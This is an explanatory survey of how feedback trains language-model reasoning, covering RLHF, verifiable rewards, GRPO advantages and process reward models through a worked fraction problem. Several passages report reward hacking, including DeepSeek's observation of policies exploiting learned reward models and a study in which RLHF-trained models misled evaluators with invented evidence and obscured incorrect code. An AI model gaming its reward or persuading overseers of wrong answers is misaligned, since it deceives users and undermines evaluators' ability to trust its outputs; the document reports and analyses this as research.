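# RLHF, process reward models and self-improvement for language-model reasoning: density of feedback, cost and plateaus

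## What kinds of feedback can train a model to reason?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which alone gives it some ability in arithmetic, algebra and logic. It does better when it writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before answering. Further training can improve this reasoning. The model attempts many problems, some kind of judge evaluates the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make attempts like the favoured ones more likely.

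Feedback can come from a person, a short program, a second network or the model itself. It can be a single judgment of the finished solution or a judgment of each line. The source of feedback and the amount per solution are separate choices, and an experiment that changes both at once cannot show which made the difference.

### One problem, one slip

Take a problem that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a study from OpenAI, to show the screen on which people marked a model's solutions. A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is three times its numerator, less 7. What is the numerator? Suppose a model writes this:

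1. Let the numerator be x.
2. The denominator is then 3x − 7.
3. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
4. Cross-multiplying, 5x = 2(3x − 7).
5. So 5x = 6x − 7.
6. So x = 7.

Step 5 doubles the 3x but not the 7. The correct line is 5x = 6x − 14, which gives x = 14 and a fraction of 14/35, which does equal 2/5. Step 6 follows correctly from step 5, but because of the earlier error, x comes to 7 and the fraction to 7/14, or 1/2.

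Each line here is a step. The DeepMind study *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) divides solutions in the same way and calls the model that writes them the policy. The policy takes the problem and the steps so far and produces a next step. It is a probability distribution over answers, so it can solve the same problem differently on different tries. Each try is called a rollout, a word also used for one sampled completion of a partial solution. A reward is a number that grades a rollout or part of it, and training pushes the policy towards higher reward. When there are too many rollouts to grade by hand, a reward model can grade them. This is a second network, usually also a language model, trained on graded examples to predict the grade.

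### Three ways to judge a solution

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A reward model learns to give the preferred answers higher scores, and the policy then trains against those scores. If the faulty solution is paired with a rollout that reaches 14, a careful reader will pick the other rollout, but the label will record only that choice and nothing about step 5. If it is paired with a wrong solution that has two errors instead of one, the faulty solution may well be preferred, because the judgment is relative. In their survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) argue that RLHF works for broad qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness but is ill-suited to reasoning, where the steps have to be consistent with one another. That criticism seems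 to fit the way RLHF is usually done better than the procedure itself, since a mathematician could be asked to compare two proofs.

Process supervision labels each step of a solution separately. The labellers hired by Lightman and colleagues marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, where neutral meant correct but making no progress. On the faulty solution, they would pass steps 1 to 4, mark step 5 negative and stop, because for most of the project the task ended at the first negative step. Uesato and colleagues' annotators also marked the first major mistake, but every later step counted as incorrect too, so step 6 would be labelled incorrect even though its own algebra is right. A network trained to predict such labels is called a process reward model (PRM). Labels can also be generated automatically, commonly by completing the solution many times from a given step and counting how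 often the answer is right.

Much of the case for process supervision is that some solutions reach the right answer by wrong working, which checking the answer alone cannot catch. Uesato and colleagues measure this as trace error, the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. Process supervision also requires somebody to decide where each step ends. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to start a new line for each step. Pan and colleagues point out that step boundaries are ambiguous in freer text, and that a fixed rule for drawing them may cut out important material.

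The third approach, self-improvement, uses no judge outside the model. The simplest version uses a vote. It samples the policy ten times on the fraction problem, treats the most common answer as correct, and rewards the rollouts that agree with it. If six rollouts end in 14, the vote correctly marks the faulty solution wrong. But if this model habitually forgets to double the 7 and six rollouts end in 7, the vote marks the faulty solution right and training strengthens the habit. Other methods reward the model's confidence in its own text; *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) lists several.

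"Self-improvement" has a wider and a narrower sense. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) uses the wider one, in which a model improves over repeated rounds without continuing human annotation, and the loop may include verifiers, reward models or a stronger teacher. Training against an answer key counts under this definition. In the narrower sense, the model itself must produce the signal that selects or rewards its outputs. Only this sense raises the question of whether a model can keep improving with no new information about what is correct.

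### Human preferences and automatic checks

When a problem has a known answer, a program can check the model's work at lower cost than a person can, by comparing the model's answer with the reference or running its code against a set of tests. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the standard form, in which the model generates several candidate solutions to a question and that question's verifier returns 1 for each one that passes and 0 for the rest. This score is called a verifiable reward, and training on it is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the idea to two 2024 releases, DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3. In the fraction problem, the program compares 7 with 14 and returns 0.

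RLHF and RLVR therefore both score whole answers, but they differ in the source of the score. Pan and colleagues express both in one mathematical framework and conclude that they differ mainly in what the reward means, and much less in the structure of the algorithm. That similarity may be why some papers blur the two. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) lists process reward models, and reward functions meant to capture human preferences, under verifiable rewards. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* says that work with externally verifiable rewards often uses an "outcome reward model", a term that properly refers to a learned network.

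In the strict sense, an outcome reward model (ORM) is a network trained on labels for whole answers to predict whether a solution is correct. Lightman and colleagues trained their ORM on labels from an automatic check, though people could have supplied them. A reward model's information can therefore come from people or from an automatic check. A preference model approximates human preferences, while an ORM can approximate an answer key, which a check without a reward model applies directly.

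These kinds of feedback also fail in different ways. People comparing answers can miss an algebra mistake in a well-presented solution, and a policy trained against a learned reward model can learn to produce text that scores higher without being better, a failure known as reward hacking. An answer check ignores presentation, but it passes solutions that reach the right answer by luck. It also needs a known correct answer, which an essay or a research plan does not have.

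### Density and source

Pan and colleagues define density by where in a solution the reward can be nonzero. A solution consists of tokens 1 to H, each with a reward r. Outcome feedback sets r to zero everywhere except at token H, where it equals the grade of the whole solution. Step-level feedback puts a value at the last token of each step and zero elsewhere. Token-level feedback puts a value at every token. If the six-line solution above runs to sixty tokens, it receives one value from outcome feedback, six from step-level feedback and sixty from token-level feedback.

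*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) explains that training usually spreads the single final reward equally over every token in the response. When the answer check returns 0 for the fraction problem, training gives the correct steps 1 to 4 the same negative weight as step 5. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which part of the response caused the failure.

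The other axis is source. The table places the main methods on both.

| | Humans | Automatic check | Another model | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One value per answer** | Preference between two answers (the raw label in RLHF) | Answer match or unit tests (verifiable reward) | Score from a preference model or an ORM | Majority vote among the model's samples; confidence |
| **One value per step** | Hand-made step labels | Labels from completing each step many times and checking the answers | Score from a PRM | Self-grading of steps |
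| **One value per token** | – | Check result that the model itself spreads over tokens | Imitation of a stronger teacher's token probabilities | Token rewards from a frozen copy of the model |

The bottom right cell is dense feedback with no outside source. *Grad2Reward* (2026) uses a judge that reads a whole answer and outputs a one-token verdict, then extracts a separate reward for each token of the answer from the judge's internal computation. The judge is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The method produces sixty values per solution, all of which depend on the initial model's existing standard of quality. An answer key provides one value per solution, but that value comes entirely from an outside source.

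Several recent methods take feedback from outside the model and have the model work out which tokens to credit or blame. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) has the model attempt a problem, collects whatever the environment returns, such as an error message, and then runs the model over the same attempt with that feedback in context. Tokens that become less probable receive a negative signal, and tokens that become more probable receive a positive one. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) does something similar with only a right-or-wrong verdict, and finds that the changes on the second reading are concentrated in a small subset of tokens. In the fraction problem, the hope is that a model told its answer was wrong would assign a lower probability to the "− 7" in step 5. The model could be mistaken in blaming that step, because the check established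 only that the answer was wrong.

*RLPR* (2025) takes a reference answer from outside the model and uses the probability that the model assigns to that answer as the reward. This reward can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, while a plain check would give only 0 or 1, but it depends on the model's own probabilities as well as on the reference answer.

The number of feedback values also does not show how much information each one contains. For example, Hübotter and colleagues reproduce an error message that reports a division by zero at line 73 of a program, so a single item of feedback gives both the error and its location. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) orders training methods by how far they compress a judgement, from a full written critique to a single preference score. The form of the feedback also affects where the training signal falls. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment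 in Self-Distillation* (2026), a critique that followed the model's own steps concentrated the signal around the tokens near the error, while a reference solution produced a more diffuse signal.

### How much a judgement can convey

A correct/incorrect verdict carries at most 1 bit of information, and it carries that much only when the two outcomes are equally likely. If 10% of a model's answers are correct, the average falls to about 0.47 bits (−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9). Most of this comes from the rare successes, because a "correct" verdict carries about 3.3 bits and an "incorrect" one only 0.15. Lightman and colleagues similarly argue that nearly every solution to a hard problem has an error somewhere, so one more negative verdict adds little. If the model never solves the problem, the verdict carries no information, and a standard training method that scores rollouts against others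 on the same problem provides no training signal.

A judge who locates the first error in a ten-step solution, or reports that there is none, chooses among eleven possible outcomes, so the label carries at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. If 10% of answers are correct and first errors are spread evenly over the ten steps, the label comes very close to that maximum, and roughly 3 of the 3.5 bits concern location. The figure is lower if errors cluster in predictable places. For the six-step fraction solution, the maximum is log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. A human preference carries at most 1 bit per pair of answers if ties are not allowed. A vote among the model's own sampled answers adds no outside information, since anyone with a copy of the model could compute the result by sampling from it.

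These figures are upper limits on how much information the feedback can carry, and they don't measure how useful it is. A labeller may mark the wrong step. Locating a mistake that the model makes once in ten thousand problems is hardly useful, whereas a bare "incorrect" on a mistake it makes habitually may be very useful. The limits also don't account for how long the feedback takes to produce. An automatic check can grade a great many rollouts in the time a person needs to find the missing factor of 2 in step 5, and many small amounts of information can add up to more than a few large ones.

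## How does a single verdict on a whole answer train a reasoner?

RLHF began with simulated robots and Atari games, where some goals, such as a good backflip, are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. A neural network learned a reward function from these choices while the agent trained to maximise it. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and about an hour of feedback was enough for the backflip. Each judgement covered only a moment of behaviour, whereas RLHF for language models uses comparisons of whole answers.

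### From comparisons to scores

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. For each ranking task, the contractors also ranked four to nine model answers to the same prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons (K(K − 1)/2 for K answers).

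The reward model learns from these pairs through the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If the scores of answers A and B are r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one will beat the other. Suppose the reward model gives 1.5 to a correct solution of the fraction problem and 0.5 to the faulty one. The gap of 1 corresponds to a predicted probability of 73% that a labeller will prefer the correct solution. The loss for a comparison is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the labeller's actual choice. Here it is 0.31 if the labeller picks the correct solution and 1.31 if they pick the faulty one. Training adjusts the network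 to lower the average loss over all the pairs.

Adding 100 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores. It reflects how strongly people tend to prefer an answer, and two wrong answers can have very different scores. People's choices are also noisy, and InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Reward models correctly predicted about 72% of choices by labellers whose data they had trained on, and about 70% of choices by other labellers. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, because the plain formula predicts almost no errors when one option is much better than the other.

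### Reward minus a penalty

Once the reward model is ready, the policy trains to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

Here x is the prompt, y is the policy's answer, and r is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability of that answer under the current policy, and π_ref(y|x) is its probability under a fixed reference policy. For InstructGPT, the reference was the model trained to imitate the contractors' answers. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The objective includes this penalty because a policy that drifts too far can produce text that the reward model overrates.

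For fixed scores, this objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the reference policy writes only the two solutions above, the correct one 25% of the time, and β is 0.5. A one-point lead in score multiplies the correct solution's odds by e², or about 7.4, so the trained policy writes it 71% of the time. If labellers had preferred the faulty solution by the same margin, the correct one would have fallen from 25% to about 4%, because the objective favours whichever solution labellers prefer.

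InstructGPT showed that training on verdicts on whole answers can work very well for general requests. Labellers preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But the prompts were mostly requests to generate text, answer questions, brainstorm or chat. A labeller can judge a short story by reading it, but has to check a long derivation to judge it.

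### When the persuasive answer is wrong

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people's approval tracks correctness after this kind of training. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. The researchers trained the model against a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare the answers of two language models. Approval rose by 9.4 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7% of its answers before and 70.2% after. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. One evaluator agreed with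 a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

The second task was programming. The researchers had too little human data to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. These tests stood in for human raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. Evaluators with ten minutes per program accepted 29.6% of the incorrect programs before the model was trained and 47.9% after. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test that the evaluator wrote. Because the reward was an automatic check, the result shows the danger of superficial judging by either a person or a program.

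When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. Both forms of training gave feedback at the same density, one value per answer, and differed only in what that value measured. The models were small, and evaluators with hours instead of minutes would presumably have caught more errors, but every comparison would have been more expensive.

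Large collections of public votes also contain simpler noise. In *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), Jung, Lee and colleagues analysed 135,634 votes from 2025 on the same website, by then called LMArena. More than 1,000 of the prompts were only greetings such as "hi there", and voters picked a winner for 79% of them, although the two answers often hardly differed. People can also prefer a style that doesn't help them. In the user study *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), participants judged claims with AI advice in several styles. Their favourite style brought no reliable gain in accuracy, and the style that helped most ranked in the middle of their preferences.

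Replacing the human rater with a language model does not remove the problem. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models changed their answers more often when a rebuttal contained more reasoning, whether or not that reasoning was correct. A casually confident rebuttal changed the answer 84.5% of the time, sometimes from right to wrong. Fuller reasoning also led to better corrections on balance, so the models responded to substance as well as to length. Yang and colleagues raise a longer-term concern that human raters' feedback may become uninformative as models approach human ability.

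### An answer check instead of a preference model

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a preliminary model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on mathematics, coding and logic problems with two equally weighted rewards that a program can compute. The accuracy reward is a verifiable reward that depends on whether the answer matches the correct one or, for code, passes a set of tests. The format reward depends on whether the model puts its reasoning between designated tags. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks, including process reward models, because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training and because retraining them takes compute.

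Training started from a pretrained model that had not first been fine-tuned on human-written solutions. At each of 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million graded solutions. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions became much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, even though the reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. This lack of constraint also made the reasoning hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the full DeepSeek-R1 model, the company added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance.

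### How GRPO turns verdicts into updates

Training has to turn a reward of 0 or 1 into a change in the network's parameters. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far a single update can move the policy. PPO also trains a value model, a second network that predicts from a partial answer how much reward will follow. The advantage is the reward minus this prediction, and it measures how much better the answer turned out than expected. The value model is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when the only reward comes at the last token.

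*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which replaces the value model's prediction with the average reward of several rollouts on the same question. The reward in that work still came from a learned model, which the researchers had trained on judgements of answer correctness. *DeepSeek-R1* kept the algorithm and used rules for the reward. If the rewards in a group of G rollouts are r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

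A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation,

where both statistics come from the same group.

Suppose the policy tries the fraction problem eight times and reaches 14 twice. Leaving format aside, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each incorrect one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Under outcome supervision, every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The advantages depend on how often the policy succeeds:

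| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each incorrect rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Rare successes and rare failures therefore produce large updates to the policy. For each token, the algorithm divides its probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that generated the rollout, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. Maximising this product makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. Clipping removes the incentive to keep moving the ratio in the same direction once it has left a set range.

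A rollout's length also affects the weight of each token, because the original version of GRPO divides each rollout's total by its number of tokens. A wrong solution of 60 tokens has a weight of about −0.0096 per token, while one of 600 tokens has a tenth of that. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a later variant that divides by the number of tokens in the whole group, so a token's weight relative to others in its group no longer depends on the length of its rollout.

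When all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives 0/0. *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantages zero, and *Reasoning Curriculum* keeps only groups that contain at least one correct and one incorrect rollout. In either case, the verdicts provide no gradient, the direction in which training would adjust the parameters. A KL penalty, if the objective includes one, can still move the policy towards the reference, but it contains no information about the problem. DeepSeek's format reward can also vary within an all-wrong group, but then the policy learns only about layout.

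These empty groups are common on hard problems. If a policy solves a problem 10% of the time, every rollout is wrong in 43% of groups of eight and 19% of groups of sixteen. At a 1% success rate, every rollout is wrong in 85% of groups of sixteen and 53% of groups of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*.

### Credit for steps and credit for luck

Sharing one advantage across a whole rollout leaves the credit assignment problem unsolved, because the faulty solution's correct steps receive the same −0.58 as step 5. Wrong steps can also be rewarded. Suppose a rollout expands 2(3x − 7) as 6x + 14, then solves 5x = 6x + 14 as x = 14. The solution to that equation is −14, but a second sign error cancels the first and produces the correct answer. The answer check returns 1, and both wrong lines receive +1.73.

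One reply to the first objection is that the misplaced credit averages out over many rollouts. Suppose all eight rollouts in the group share their first four steps, and then six forget to double the 7 while two remember. The shared steps receive two pushes of +1.73 and six of −0.58, which add up to zero. The faulty version of step 5 receives a total of −3.46, and the correct version +3.46. The updates therefore single out the decisive step without any label for it, because the successful and unsuccessful rollouts differ at that step.

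Real rollouts differ in many ways at once, and some of those differences coincide with success by chance. If four of the eight rollouts call the numerator n instead of x, there is a 21% chance that both correct rollouts are among them. The choice of n then receives a total of +2.31, although it has no bearing on the answer. It is equally likely that both correct rollouts use x, which gives n a total of −2.31. These chance effects cancel out over enough groups, and an automatic check makes it practical to score a great many. But a long solution contains more irrelevant choices, and each one adds noise. *DeepSeekMath* suggests that a reward only at the end may be neither sufficient nor efficient for complex mathematics, although R1-Zero's later results show that such a reward can still improve reasoning a great deal.

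Averaging does not help with lucky answers, because the error is systematic. If the policy usually makes both sign errors together, the check rewards the pair every time, and more rollouts on the same problem only reinforce them. A wider range of problems can help, since on many of them the second error will not cancel the first. Uesato and colleagues' trace error measures how often a solution with a correct answer contains a wrong step.

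Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical version of this concern in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*. They distinguish the reasoning a problem requires from shortcuts, which are surface patterns that happen to predict the answer in the training data. They assume that shortcuts are much easier to learn and that, once the shortcut is known, the reasoning adds nothing to predicting the training reward. Training on outcomes then favours the shortcut. Suppose the shortcut agrees with the correct reasoning on a share η of the possible kinds of problem, and its average loss on the rest is at least δ. The loss on new kinds of problem is then at least (1 − η)δ, however many more examples of the old kinds are added to the training set.

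This argument depends mostly on the second assumption. That assumption is plausible for near-identical exercises, where the wording may reveal the method, but less plausible for varied competition problems with numerical answers, where a surface pattern would have to produce the right number repeatedly. The result therefore supports checking models on altered problems, but it does not show that outcome rewards generally produce shortcuts.

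### Where DeepSeek uses each reward

DeepSeek still used preference rewards to train the full DeepSeek-R1 model. The model first learned from a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. After another round of supervised training, a second reinforcement learning stage used rule-based rewards for mathematics, coding and logic problems, and learned reward models to score responses to general requests.

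The helpfulness reward model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers compared by an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than by people. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order. DeepSeek discarded pairs without a clear winner and kept the preferred and rejected answers at comparable lengths, so that the reward model would not learn to favour longer ones. The helpfulness score covered only the final summary that the user sees, to limit its influence on the reasoning. A separate safety model, trained on 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe, scored both the reasoning and the summary.

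The second reinforcement learning stage lasted 1,700 steps, but preference rewards applied only in the last 400 because DeepSeek found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) offers another explanation, that preference rewards became workable only after earlier stages had established the model's reasoning ability. DeepSeek's results are consistent with the two rewards improving different abilities. Over the final stage, the model's score on ArenaHard, a test of user preference, rose from 75.6 to 92.3, while its AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. However, the stage changed several things at once, and the model had already been trained extensively on reasoning.

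Later research on mathematical reasoning still uses answer checks. *Reasoning Curriculum* rewards only correctness, omitting format rewards because they can hinder exploration. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools while solving mathematics problems, also scores rollouts with a rule-based verifier. Both omit the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the reference policy. One of the main reasons for that penalty is to stop the policy from exploiting a learned reward model, and this reason is weaker when there is no such model.

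For tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, DeepSeek used human annotation to create training examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

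## How does a process reward model score each step?

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution separately, whereas GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same credit or blame. A PRM is usually a language model with a small change to its output. It reads the problem and the solution up to the end of a step, then scores that step.

Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 to predict one extra token after each step, labelling the step positive, neutral or negative. The step's score is the probability of a favourable token. Each prediction depends only on the text before it, so one pass over a finished solution produces all the scores. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen team instead replaced the layer that predicts the next token with a small one that outputs a number.

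Training compares each score r with a label y, which is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, and lowers the total of

−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)].

Suppose the PRM gives 0.8 to step 5 of the faulty fraction solution, the step that forgets to double the 7. The label is 0, so the loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61. Lowering the score to 0.1 would cut the loss to 0.11.

### One score for a whole solution

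In best-of-N selection, a model writes N solutions and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This requires a single score per solution, which is usually obtained from a PRM by multiplying the step scores or taking the lowest. Suppose one solution works through the fraction problem correctly in six lines, while another fits the faulty working into three.

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum |
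|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, six lines | 0.90 each | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Faulty, three lines | 0.98, 0.70, 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

Multiplying the step scores selects the faulty solution because six scores slightly below 1 reduce the product more than one lower score does. Using the minimum score selects the correct solution, but it would not distinguish a solution with one step at 0.70 from a solution with five such steps.

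The product has a clear meaning if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier ones are. It is then the probability that the whole solution is free of errors. The probability that the first error is at step j is

(1 − r_j) × r_1 × … × r_(j−1).

For the faulty solution, this gives 0.30 × 0.98, or 29%, for the second line. Lightman and colleagues used the product, though they acknowledged that it slightly favours shorter solutions. In their test, all four combinations of scoring method (product or minimum) and way of counting neutral steps gave results within one percentage point of each other.

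### Correct so far, or likely to end well?

A step score can measure whether the reasoning so far is correct or how likely the solution is to reach the right answer from that step. Zhang and colleagues use the name process reward model (PRM) only for models that score correctness, and call models that predict future success value models. Many published PRMs are value models in this sense because of how their developers produced the labels.

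The two meanings can disagree completely, because a correct step may leave no chance of success. In the warehouse puzzle Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them. Pushing a box into a corner is a legal move, but the box can never leave, so if the corner is not a target the puzzle is lost. A wrong step can also leave some chance of success, because the model may recover from it. After writing 5x = 6x − 7 by mistake, it may get x = 7, substitute that back into the fraction, get 1/2 instead of 2/5, and find the missing factor.

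What the scores mean also determines how to combine them. A correct solution to a hard problem might have success chances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0 after its four steps. The product is 0.06 and the minimum is 0.2, and both are low only because the problem looked hard at the start. The last score already takes the whole solution into account. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for PRMs trained to predict success, while the product and the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on judgements of correctness.

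### Labels from people

Human labellers usually stop at the first error because a later step can be valid algebra applied to a wrong line, as in step 6 of the faulty fraction solution. Stopping there also takes about as much work as judging a whole solution, since, as Lightman and colleagues point out, a labeller without an answer key judges a solution by looking for its first mistake.

The labellers for the PRM800K dataset saw the final answer but no worked solution, so that they wouldn't be steered towards one method. The researchers mostly gave them solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current PRM rated highly, since the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. Labellers had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on a 30-question entry test. The dataset surely contains some mistakes, but this threshold doesn't give the error rate of the people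 who passed. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, therefore read too much into it when they infer that up to a quarter of the final labels may be wrong.

### Labels from finishing the solution many times

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with a language model and an answer key. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a model called the completer finish it eight times, and checked the answers. The resulting Monte Carlo label for the step is either soft (the share of completions that reach the right answer) or hard (1 if at least one completion does, 0 otherwise).

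Suppose the completer produces these results on the end of the faulty fraction solution:

| Step | Completions that reach 14 | Soft label | Hard label | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 | Correct |
| 5: 5x = 6x − 7 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 | First error |
| 6: x = 7 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | None |

One completion reached the correct answer despite the error in step 5, so the hard label marks that step as correct and places the error at step 6. The soft label drops sharply at step 5, as it should, but it also gives step 4 only 0.75 even though that step is correct.

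A correct step can also be labelled wrong. If the completer succeeds only 10% of the time from a correct step in a hard problem, all eight completions fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the hard label is 0. A wrong step from which the completer recovers 10% of the time has the same chance of each label. More sampling does not separate the two steps, because the labels measure the completer's chance of success rather than the step's correctness. With 32 completions, both steps are labelled 1 about 97% of the time.

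Zhang and colleagues sampled eight completions per step and tested how many had to reach the correct answer for the step to count as correct. Requiring more than one made the PRM worse. Hard and soft labels performed about equally on the raw data, but hard labels were clearly better after the researchers removed many of the unreliable labels. They suggest that soft labels blur the distinction between right and wrong by giving many correct steps a value below 1.

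Labelling every step this way repeats a lot of work. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses binary search to find the first error. Suppose that error is at step 5. Some completions from step 3 succeed, so the error must come later. All the completions from step 5 fail, so the error is at step 4 or 5. Some completions from step 4 succeed, which leaves step 5. At eight completions per check, these three checks take 24 completions, compared with 40 for checking steps 1 to 5 in turn. In a solution of 32 steps, the search needs about 40 completions, while checking all but the last step needs 248. With k completions per check and M steps, the number of completions grows as k log M instead of kM.

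The search can fail if a check is misleading. If one completion from step 5 recovers by chance, the search rules out the half that contains the error and wrongly selects step 6. Luo and colleagues' full method, OmegaPRM, also stores completions in a tree and starts new searches from them, so one problem provides many labelled steps. It prioritises completions that went wrong from a point where most others succeeded, since these contain mistakes the model could have avoided. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) shortens the search further by choosing the starting point based on the problem's difficulty. In a sample of 22,000 faulty solutions, difficulty correlated strongly with the position of the first error.

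The same completions can also be used to estimate progress, the change in the chance of success from one step to the next. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) proposes rewarding this change instead of the chance itself. In the table above, step 5 lowers the chance from 0.75 to 0.125, so its progress is −0.625. A line that merely restates the problem makes roughly no progress, although its soft label might be 0.75. Rewarding progress removes an incentive to pad a solution with harmless steps, because progress over all the steps adds up to the final chance minus the initial one, however many steps there are. But the difference between two estimates is noisier than either estimate. When the chance is near 0.5, an estimate from eight completions has a standard error of 0.18, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.25, so eight completions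 per step are too few to detect a small gain.

### Labels from a judge or a planner

A language model can also judge the steps directly, without completions. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model, check every step in a large set of solutions that already had Monte Carlo labels, and kept only the solutions where both methods located the error at the same step, about 40% of the set. A PRM trained on these found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, and clearly better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels. Filtering by agreement works because the two methods tend to fail for different reasons. A judge may miss a subtle error in a convincing argument, while Monte Carlo labelling goes wrong when completions recover from an error or fail on a hard problem.

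Some problems allow exact labels. Pisano and Navigli used planning puzzles such as Sokoban and the Tower of Hanoi, written in a formal language that specifies when each action is allowed and what it changes. A conventional search program finds a shortest plan from any position, and simple rules then grade each candidate action:

| Action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Not allowed in the current position | 0 |
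| Allowed, but makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Leads to a position from which the best plan has to backtrack | 0.5 |
| Allowed, but not part of any shortest plan | 0.75 |
| Part of a shortest plan | 1 |

Templates turn the actions into sentences. The method labelled about a million steps without sampling from a language model. Its scale mixes the two meanings of a step score, since 0 means the action is illegal and the other values depend on where the action leads. A value model would give a dead end 0 because it has no chance of success, while a strict model of correctness would give it 1. The labels are exact only in that they follow the rules exactly. The method also works only on problems that fit the formal language, and the template sentences sound so unlike ordinary reasoning that Pisano and Navigli mainly use them to supplement other data.

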